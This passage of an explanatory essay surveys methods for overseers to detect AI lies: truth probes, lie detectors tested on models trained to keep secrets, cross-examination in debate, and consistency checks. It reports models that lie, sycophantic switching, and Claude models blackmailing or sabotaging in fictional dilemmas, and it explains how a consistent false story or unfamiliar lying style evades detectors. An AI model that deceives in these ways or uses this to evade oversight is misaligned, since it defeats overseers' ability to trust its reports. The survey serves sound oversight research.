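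These tasks, though, are hard for the model but easy for people, who could count German cities with an atlas. An overseer worries about the opposite case. When a probe fails on three-step arithmetic, the model may not have worked out the answer, which would leave the probe nothing to read. The five-city result is more worrying because another probe could read the answer. Still, the largest model in the study had about nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

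Alex Mallen and colleagues had tested a situation closer to the overseer's in 2023. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used probes to look for the right answer inside the models. The probes often found it when the model's output was wrong. The probes also worked, though less well, on questions harder than those they were trained on.

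### One signal or a sum of several

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in the larger model Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes for any one kind worked well on the others but almost entirely failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

One test measured sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Some of these switches may have been sincere, since deferring to someone with a doctorate in mathematics is often reasonable. In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so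 true statements counted as lies. A probe for literal truth should fail that test, so the sycophancy result is more informative.

When the team trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them. The result is weaker evidence for a single signal than it seems. Suppose a network marks truth in geography by adding a vector **a** to its activity and falsehood by subtracting it, and does the same in chemistry with a vector **b** perpendicular to **a**. A probe with weights **a** + **b** then gives the scores

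(**a** + **b**)·(±**a**) = ±|**a**|² and (**a** + **b**)·(±**b**) = ±|**b**|²

It is always right in both subjects, although they share no signal. It scores every statement 0 in a third subject, which has its own perpendicular vector.

Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general directions may be combinations of this sort. They tested whether a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses the directions by pushing its activity along them as it answered factual questions. Pushing along most of the topic-specific directions made the model slightly more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly less so. If the model doesn't use the general direction, we have less reason to expect that direction to keep tracking truth on unfamiliar questions.

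The team also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe for domain A will work in domain B:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, adjusted by Σ, the covariance of the network's activity on the test data. With this adjustment, directions in which the activity hardly varies count for little. The adjusted cosine explains 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But an overseer can't use it as a warning, because it requires a probe for domain B, and she lacks the labels to train one.

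Developers can change how widely a truth signal is shared, apparently without meaning to. In the original 70-billion-parameter model, trained only to predict text, probes for other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy. This fell to 0.62 after the model was trained as a chat assistant. So the assumption is partly about training, not just about the world. Nobody has shown how to train a network so that the signal stays the same on questions without labels.

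### From false statements to lies

An overseer often wants to know whether the model believes what it says. A lie is commonly defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts, and reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in how the released code set the alarm threshold. After correcting it, that figure is 73.2%.

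Such detectors did worse on Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published later in 2025. In many of its settings, they did about as well as chance. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the collection to test whether probes detect lying in general, by scoring them on three types of lie they were not trained on. The data covers all three types for only one of the four models.

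Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that such tests are hard to interpret, because experimenters seldom know whether a model is lying. If they train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this or may say it by reflex. In either case the model isn't lying, so a detector that reports no lie would be right, but the test would count it as wrong. To avoid this, experimenters have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose.

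Cooney and colleagues accepted this limit and built 13 models with secrets that show up in their written reasoning. One believes that the user is a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes the feminine "allée", but if asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. To verify such beliefs, the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed them. They also checked that some of the models acted on their beliefs in unfamiliar tasks. They then compared these models, which were trained to lie, with models that were only prompted to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.50.

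| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe (Goldowsky-Dill's method) | Activity while the model replies | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activity as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Yes-or-no leanings on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe still tended to score trained lies above honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the team had set its threshold on ordinary text, and that threshold no longer separated lies from honest replies. An overseer would have the same problem, because she can't adjust a threshold for lies she has no examples of.

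Training was not the only cause of the drop. When the researchers used a prompt to give an ordinary model the same secret about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did badly, which suggests that this style of lying was already too unfamiliar to them. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so training probably caused its drop.

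Encouragingly, every detector worked better on more capable models, across 31 open models with two billion to a trillion parameters. This trend applies only to prompted lies, and none of the models had learned to evade the detectors. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but are far from being able to show, for example, that a model is at least 95% likely not to have a certain goal.

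An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why such judges may become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes methods that inspect internal activity more urgent, even though the probes are weaker on the evidence so far.

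### Habits that carry over

An overseer could also train the model to behave well on cases she can judge, without examining the network's internals, and rely on that behaviour carrying over to cases she can't. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, much as people may one day have to train AI that is more capable than they are. The strong models usually did better than their teachers, but not as well as when trained on correct labels. As with the direct translator and the human simulator, the method works only if the right answer is easier for the strong model to learn than what its teacher would say, mistakes included.

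*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) measured how far good behaviour generalises from different kinds of training. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
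| The same, with replies that discuss the ethics of the situation | about 3% |
| A larger set of such replies | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on *their* dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice examples looked least like the tests, yet training on them worked as well as the best other method and used about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on cases that resembled the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in audits it had not targeted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such cases, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than its successors in situations far from its training.

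Habits can therefore spread a long way, but unreliably. The advice examples worked only because Claude had rewritten each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can receive identical alignment training and still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they learned from beforehand.

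Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But they chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with problems like scalable oversight and ELK, where success is hard to measure.

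Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, rewarded open models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, following an earlier experiment by OpenAI. GPT-OSS-20B improved on unfamiliar topics and on general alignment tests. The effect was much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Findings by Kutasov and colleagues at the same company are compatible with this. They tried many training datasets and could see which ones generalized because they had tests for the behaviour they wanted. An overseer could not make that comparison on questions that nobody can check.

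### Failing where nobody can look

If a model doesn't represent truth the same way across topics, a probe for truth can pass every test and still be useless for its purpose. Suppose an overseer trains a probe on 20 topics and it also works on five that she held back. She then has good reason to trust it on similar topics. But the questions she can't answer differ systematically from those topics, because they lie where human knowledge runs out and popular opinion is most likely to be wrong.

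Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data available, but warn that new types of deception may still go undetected. Varied data helps because it separates truth from more of the things that usually accompany it. In the example of the bats and the bananas, a few labelled misconceptions would be enough to correct the weights. But even varied data can't separate truth from an error that all the labellers share.

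An alarm from a probe is still useful, because it shows the overseer where to look, and she may find evidence she can judge for herself. The absence of an alarm is much harder to interpret. The model may be honest, or it may represent this kind of falsehood in a way the probe never learned to recognise. Retesting on questions she can answer won't show which is true, because the probe would pass in either case.

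## Lies are harder to keep consistent than truths

A probe needs labelled examples, and an overseer has none for questions she can't answer. She can still see when two of an AI's answers conflict, even if she doesn't know which is false. Consistency-based lie detection assumes that checking for such conflicts will eventually expose a lying AI.

### From one lie to many

True statements never contradict one another, since they all describe the same world. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and the vault's AI says that it is safe. The lie conflicts with other facts, such as the drop in weight that the sensor under the pedestal registered. To hide the conflict, the AI must also lie about the sensor, and then about the maintenance log that shows the sensor was working. The more questions the overseer asks, the more false answers the AI has to keep consistent, and eventually, the argument goes,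 it contradicts itself. If each new lie has an independent 2% chance of contradicting an earlier answer, 100 lies produce a contradiction about 87% of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* argued in 2008 that facts are connected in ways nobody fully knows, so a perfect lie is very hard to tell. His *Dark Side Epistemology* gives the example of someone who picks up a pebble from a driveway and tells a geologist that it came from a beach, without knowing what a geologist can learn from a stone. But a geologist replied that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so this lie would have worked, as any lie can if the evidence would look the same were it true.

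### Lies that hold together

Some lies have almost no consequences that anyone can check. If an AI tosses a coin that nobody else sees, gets tails and reports heads, nobody can expose the lie by asking more questions. A lie about whether it opened a file is riskier, because the computer may have logged the access.

Even a lie with many consequences may require few false answers. An AI that knows what happened in the vault can tell the truth about everything unrelated to the theft. If only 12 of the overseer's 1,000 questions relate to the theft, the AI has to keep only those 12 answers consistent, and the overseer may not know which 12 they are.

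The chance of a slip also needn't stay at 2%. A person who lies has to invent details and remember them. A capable AI could instead start from one false premise, that the thief never came, and work out each answer from it, so the hundredth answer would be no harder than the first. A human simulator also has a complete false story, because it reports what a person watching the video would believe. If that person's beliefs are consistent, its answers will be too, however long the questioning lasts.

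Philosophers have a general version of this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls the alternative systems objection. For any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is just as coherent but incompatible with it, so coherence alone can't show which is true.

Contradictions can be hard to spot. Suppose an AI says in three separate answers that the guard arrived before the cleaner, the cleaner before the thief, and the thief before the guard. Any two of these answers can be true, but not all three. A set of 1,000 answers has about 500,000 pairs to compare, but more than 166 million groups of three.

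Honest speakers also contradict themselves, because they make mistakes and forget things. Suppose an honest AI contradicts itself in 30% of long interviews and a lying one in 60%. A contradiction then only doubles the odds that the AI is lying. If one AI in 100 lies, the probability rises from 1% to about 2%. A contradiction is useful evidence of lying only if it is much more common among liars.

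### What gives human liars away

In 1999 the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall suggested that inconsistency might be a sign of honesty, contrary to the common belief that it is a sign of lying. A truthful witness reconstructs an event from memory each time, so details change between tellings, while a liar who wants to seem credible prepares a story and repeats it. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* makes the same point about good liars.

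*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It measures each difference between liars and truth-tellers by g, which is the gap between the two groups' average consistency divided by the typical spread within each group. The last column of the table converts g into a probability, assuming consistency scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. A probability of 50% would mean that consistency doesn't help distinguish liars from truth-tellers.

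| What the researchers compared | g | Chance that a random truth-teller is more consistent than a random liar |
|---|---|---|
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The data on repeated statements are almost ten times as likely if liars and truth-tellers are equally consistent as if they differ. Within single statements there is a small difference, which comes mainly from rare contradictions. Outside evidence is much more revealing, especially when interviewers disclose it late or gradually. For example, a suspect who doesn't know that the police have his fingerprints may deny having been in the room.

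These results count against the idea that a false story will contradict itself. Human liars mostly contradict facts that they don't know the interviewer has. An overseer could likewise withhold some of her evidence from the AI, but the vault's AI may know more about the cameras and sensors than she does.

Another approach is to look for signs of mental effort. Vrij (2010) describes interviews that add to suspects' mental load, on the assumption that lying is often harder than telling the truth and leaves less capacity to spare. *Does deception involve more cognitive control than truth-telling?* (2023) supports that assumption. It reviewed recordings of brain activity from 32 papers with 1,091 participants and found that deception involves more cognitive control.

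Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) reviewed studies of interviews that add mental burdens, encourage people to say more, or ask unexpected questions. These interviews led to correct verdicts on 67% of lies and 67% of truths, compared with 47% and 57% for standard interviews. They still led to wrong verdicts on about a third of both lies and truths.

The findings about effort may not carry over to AI. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, whether or not the word is part of a lie. A lie might still be too difficult for the model to work out, but the difficulty wouldn't show up as a pause.

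Unexpected questions seem more promising. In a 2009 experiment by Vrij's team, some pairs of people had lunch together while others made up a lunch. When interviewed separately, the lying pairs agreed about as well as the truthful ones on predictable questions, such as what they had done in the restaurant. But lying partners contradicted each other more on questions they hadn't prepared for, such as who finished eating first.

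### Cross-examining a copy

With an AI, a questioner can make separate interviews stricter by interviewing copies of the same speaker. Barnes and colleagues added this kind of cross-examination to debate after finding that dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous words.

The trick is to argue for a conclusion Y from an ambiguous claim X. In one sense X is true but doesn't imply Y, and in another it implies Y but is false. The liar adopts the first sense when the honest debater attacks X, and the second when the honest debater attacks the step from X to Y.

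In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases (it pushes aside more water), so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't show that the total displacement increases. If it means the ice together with the air, its displacement doesn't change. Explaining this took more words than the honest debater had, and the explanation often failed in practice.

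With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent made the claim, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy hasn't seen which part of the argument will later be in dispute, so it can't pick the meaning that would help it there. If it says the word covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step to the overflow, and if it says the word includes the air, the claim about displacement. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

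The same method works on a false count of primes. A debater who claims there are five primes up to 10 (there are four) might say that three are "up to 5" and two are "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, its two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5. If it excludes 5, it contains only 7. A copy of the debater has to say whether the range includes 5 before it knows which objection is coming.

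Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory. Suppose each intermediate state of a computation is too long for the judge to read. A liar can describe the states vaguely and fill in the details to suit whichever step is in dispute. Copies of the liar saved at the start have no information about the dispute, so their answers work like a written record that the liar can't revise. The honest debater can question them about single bits of the states until the dispute narrows to one step. Barnes and colleagues proved that debate can then reach beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Barnes and Christiano later stressed that this result, like the original theorem, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

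Cross-examination can work even when a false story is consistent. A liar who settles every detail in advance will answer consistently, but can't change those details later, so the honest debater can lead the judge to a false one. This works only if the honest debater can find the false detail and the judge can recognise it. An overseer who only compared the copies' answers would learn that the story was complete but couldn't tell whether it was true.

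The rules also have weaknesses. They let a debater ask a copy the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If an honest debater gives an odd answer 2% of the time, at least one will turn up in ten attempts about 18% of the time. Barnes and colleagues worried more about liars who combine evasion with inconsistency. They also noted that a debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while coordinating with its own copies. Since the opponent is also a copy, they thought the game might have no stable solution, which could make training erratic.

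### Witnesses who agree

An overseer may also want to treat agreement as evidence that an answer is true. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why this can be reasonable even when witnesses are unreliable. There are so many possible false stories that people who invent them independently will seldom choose the same one.

Suppose two witnesses each name the culprit among ten suspects with probability 0.6, and otherwise pick one of the nine innocent suspects at random. They agree on the right person with probability 0.6² = 0.36. They agree on a wrong one with probability 9 × (0.4/9)², or about 0.018. If they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

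0.36 / (0.36 + 0.018) ≈ 95%

If the second witness always copies the first, the chance stays at 60%. It rises to about 70% if the second witness copies half the time, and to about 87% if the second witness copies one time in ten.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. If one innocent suspect looks just like the culprit and every mistaken witness names him, agreement raises the chance of being right only to about 69%, even though no witness copied another. A popular misconception likewise makes agreement weaker evidence when people or AIs answer a factual question independently.

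Lewis thought that each witness must also have some credibility to begin with, but Laurence BonJour argued that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish the truth even if none was credible alone. In the example, a witness with no credibility names the culprit one time in ten, as often as someone guessing. Two such witnesses who agree are still right only 10% of the time. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved in general that if reports are independent given the facts and each is worthless alone, their agreement is worthless too.

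When an overseer asks one model the same question 50 times, the answers are much like testimony from witnesses who copied one another. Fifty matching answers make a random slip unlikely, which is why repeated votes worked in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. But because every answer comes from the same network, a mistaken belief or a settled intention to deceive would also produce 50 matching answers. If the model always repeats itself and is right about such questions 60% of the time, its answer is still only 60% likely to be right after 50 repetitions. Rewording the question may expose a careless answer, but it doesn't make the answers independent.

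*The Consistency of Repeated Witness Testimony* reports that people judging a case rely too heavily on a single witness who repeats a claim. Asking different models helps more if their mistakes differ, as with jurors.

### When a more coherent story is less likely

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely that they are all true. In their example, a detective has several witnesses who say they saw Mr Dunnit commit a murder and another who says he was 200 miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. The twin would explain the conflicting reports, but including him in the story adds a claim that could be false.

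Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson pointed out that Klein and Warfield had calculated how likely the claims were in themselves, without counting the fact that someone had reported them. Once the reports count as evidence, a longer and more coherent story can be more probable than a shorter one.

Two later results are harder to avoid. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that the reliability of witnesses can affect which of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, so no measure based only on the reports' content can always rank them correctly. In 2005, Olsson proved a similar result for just two witnesses who say the same thing.

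A small example shows how this happens. One proposed measure of the coherence of two claims, A and B, is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

If two witnesses name the same person from k equally likely suspects, the measure equals k. It grows with k because agreement is more striking when there are more names to choose from. Suppose some witnesses saw the culprit and the rest name a suspect at random, possibly the right one. The table gives the chance that two independent witnesses who agree are right.

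| Share of witnesses who saw the culprit | Two suspects (coherence 2) | Ten suspects (coherence 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 93% |

The more striking agreement is slightly more likely to be true if the witnesses are good, but much less likely if they are poor, because the culprit is harder to guess among ten suspects and two poor witnesses are too few to make up for that. A measure that ranked the less striking agreement higher would therefore be wrong when the witnesses are good.

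The theorems rule out a guarantee, but coherence may still be a useful guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. An overseer has less reason to rely on that tendency if the AI chooses its story for its coherence. Lewis saw the same problem with witnesses who "got together and fudged their stories into agreement".

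Training an AI to be consistent could make this worse. If developers reward answers that never conflict, a human simulator with a complete false story scores at least as well as an honest AI, and better than an honest AI that sometimes makes mistakes.

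## What consistency tests on language models detect

The falsehoods that today's language models produce are often inconsistent, although a false story can be consistent. Researchers have looked for contradictions inside the network and in a model's answers to related questions.

### A probe trained without labels

Most truth probes learn from labelled statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without the labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It has four steps:

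1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the network's internal activity at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average activity for "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, adjusting its weights to make a penalty, the *loss*, as small as possible.

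If the probe gives the two texts the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for that pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. Suppose the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 if both probabilities were 0.5, and zero if one were 1 and the other 0.

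Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05, so the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy. They also noted that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels. If A is in one group and B is in the other, "A and B" must be false, so the group it falls into is the false one.

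The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time. For one model, opening the prompt with a series of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The strange prompt may simply have confused the model, since a series of correct answers affected the models in much the same way. An overseer needs a way to read the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. The probe appeared to provide this here, but Burns and colleagues did not test it on deliberate lies.

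### Features that are as consistent as truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

(h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

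which is the best possible score. A probe that reported what most people believe would also score perfectly if it always gave a definite answer.

The team ran experiments because the theorem doesn't show that a simple probe can read such a property from a real network, or that training would find it. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. A probe meant to separate positive reviews from negative ones then did no better than guessing, and many training runs produced a probe that detected the added word perfectly. In a second experiment, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probe tracked her opinion instead of the review, though it may only have detected whether the last word matched her opinion.

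In a third, subtler experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company. Almost half the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, matched her wrong answers about companies and were right about everything else. Probes trained on labels worked well throughout, so the networks did contain the right answers.

The demand for consistency may have contributed little to CCS's results. A standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the paired texts differ most made similar predictions. It had scored 70.1% in the original tests, against 71.2% for CCS. Both methods seem to find whichever difference is most prominent in the network's activity, which is sometimes the difference between true and false.

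CCS therefore needs a stronger assumption about the world than that truths are consistent with one another. Either few other things that a network represents must be equally consistent, or truth must stand out among those that are. Burns argues that there would be few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Even if the list were short, an overseer might be unable to tell truth from a misconception she shares.

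In 2024 Walter Laurito and colleagues tried to make truth easier to detect by sorting the network's activity into clusters and subtracting the average within each one, which should remove a distraction like "Banana". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on CCS and still interprets the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. The theorem shows that a low loss alone can't justify that interpretation.

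### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, answered the critique by adding a second requirement. Their method has a model label a set of examples itself, then trains the model on those labels. It scores a set of labels by

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

where each label's probability is the one the model gives it after seeing all the others, and α sets how much the first part counts. Labels that follow a single concept, such as "this calculation is correct", make one another predictable. So do labels that are all "true", which is why the second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem correct. The search typically starts from eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It repairs any contradictions and mostly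 keeps the changes that raise the score.

The table compares accuracy after training on these labels with the accuracy of CCS and with training on reference labels.

| Task | CCS | Model's own labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) |
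| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the method brought out an ability the model could not have learned from their labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's own human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

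The result on misconceptions is the most encouraging for an overseer, because the search found the true answers even though labels that followed popular belief would presumably also have predicted one another. But informed people have already corrected these well-known misconceptions, often in text that a model learns from. The search may have found what informed people say, which would not help an overseer with questions that nobody can answer.

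The method failed on a task designed to show its limits, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model's only instruction was to choose the better poem, and it did no better than guessing. The method can bring out only a concept that is already *salient*, or prominent in the model's representation of the task. Contradictions again played a minor part. Removing the penalty for them often left the best results unchanged, but it made the search more likely to give every example the same label.

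*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when something else is more salient than truth. A model could sort the political statements in one test either by accuracy or by political leaning, and most methods sorted by leaning even when prompted for accuracy. Another test used training sets in which nearly all the computer commands were safe, as in practice. A third mixed maths with political opinions, where a good method should be confident only about the maths.

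The team tested CCS, a less compute-intensive variant of Wen and colleagues' method, and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Larger ones might do better, but size alone is no reason to expect truth to become the most salient feature of a question.

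### Contradictions in chess and forecasts

Other tests need only a model's answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts with chess, where programs play far better than the people checking them. If a position has no pawns and castling isn't possible, rotating or mirroring the board produces an equivalent position. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 200,000 random positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

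In a position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had made it. Even a novice can see that at least one of these estimates is wrong. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced such inconsistencies only by a factor of three to seven. A program designed to look for them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

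The same team asked GPT-4, then a leading model, for forecasts. The table shows how often its answers strongly violated three rules of probability, and what changed when the team prompted it to consider each question together with its opposite.

| What should hold | Original prompt | Prompt with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
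| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The two increases may be due to chance. Still, improving one kind of consistency clearly didn't bring the others along with it.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put a price on contradictions. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5, and will trade at those prices bets that pay 1 if they win. A trader who sells it both bets collects 1.20 and has to pay out exactly 1, for a sure profit of 0.20. In the researchers' version, prices move as the trader trades, as they do in some prediction markets. For an event with probability p and an opposite with probability q, the sure profit is then

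−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

or about 0.04 in this example. The formula counts a gap of the same size more heavily near certainty. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01, which also miss 100% by ten points, give about 0.06.

Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened (1 or 0). The Brier score's correlation with the overall profit measure was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The most informative check compared P(A and B) with P(A) × P(B given A), and its correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. The simplest check, on an event and its opposite, had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that did better on it were, if anything, less accurate.

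Part of the correlation exists because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested the connection more directly by adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were not reliably more accurate, and they did no better on checks the adjustment hadn't targeted. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks.

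Language models seem to become more consistent as they learn more about the world, but they don't seem to learn much about the world from being trained for consistency. After reinforcement learning on forecasting, the model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) had 15% fewer violations by the profit measure, though it became less consistent about events and their opposites. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which surveys such work, notes that training on how events turned out can reduce contradictions without targeting them.

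Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, checked a fixed set of forecasts for all contradictions at once. They asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate session. In one case the answers were about 0.40 and 0.38 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.82 for the two combined. The sure profit a bettor could make from such contradictions ranged from 0.002 to 0.2 per unit staked across the models, while their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Rankings of the models by sure profit and by Brier score agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. But irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the contradictions tenfold, so the measure also reflects how sensitive a model is to wording.

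### Lies and guesses

Contradictory forecasts are usually mistakes, but an overseer also wants to catch lies. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked it follow-up questions. It maintained its lies more than 80% of the time without being told to. They therefore looked for a change in its behaviour rather than a contradiction.

The detector asks the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, each in a separate copy of the conversation. Some questions are about lying, some are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and some are nonsense. A simple classifier, trained on GPT-3.5's answers after lies and after honest replies, then estimates from the answers whether the model lied. It needs no information about the subject of the lie.

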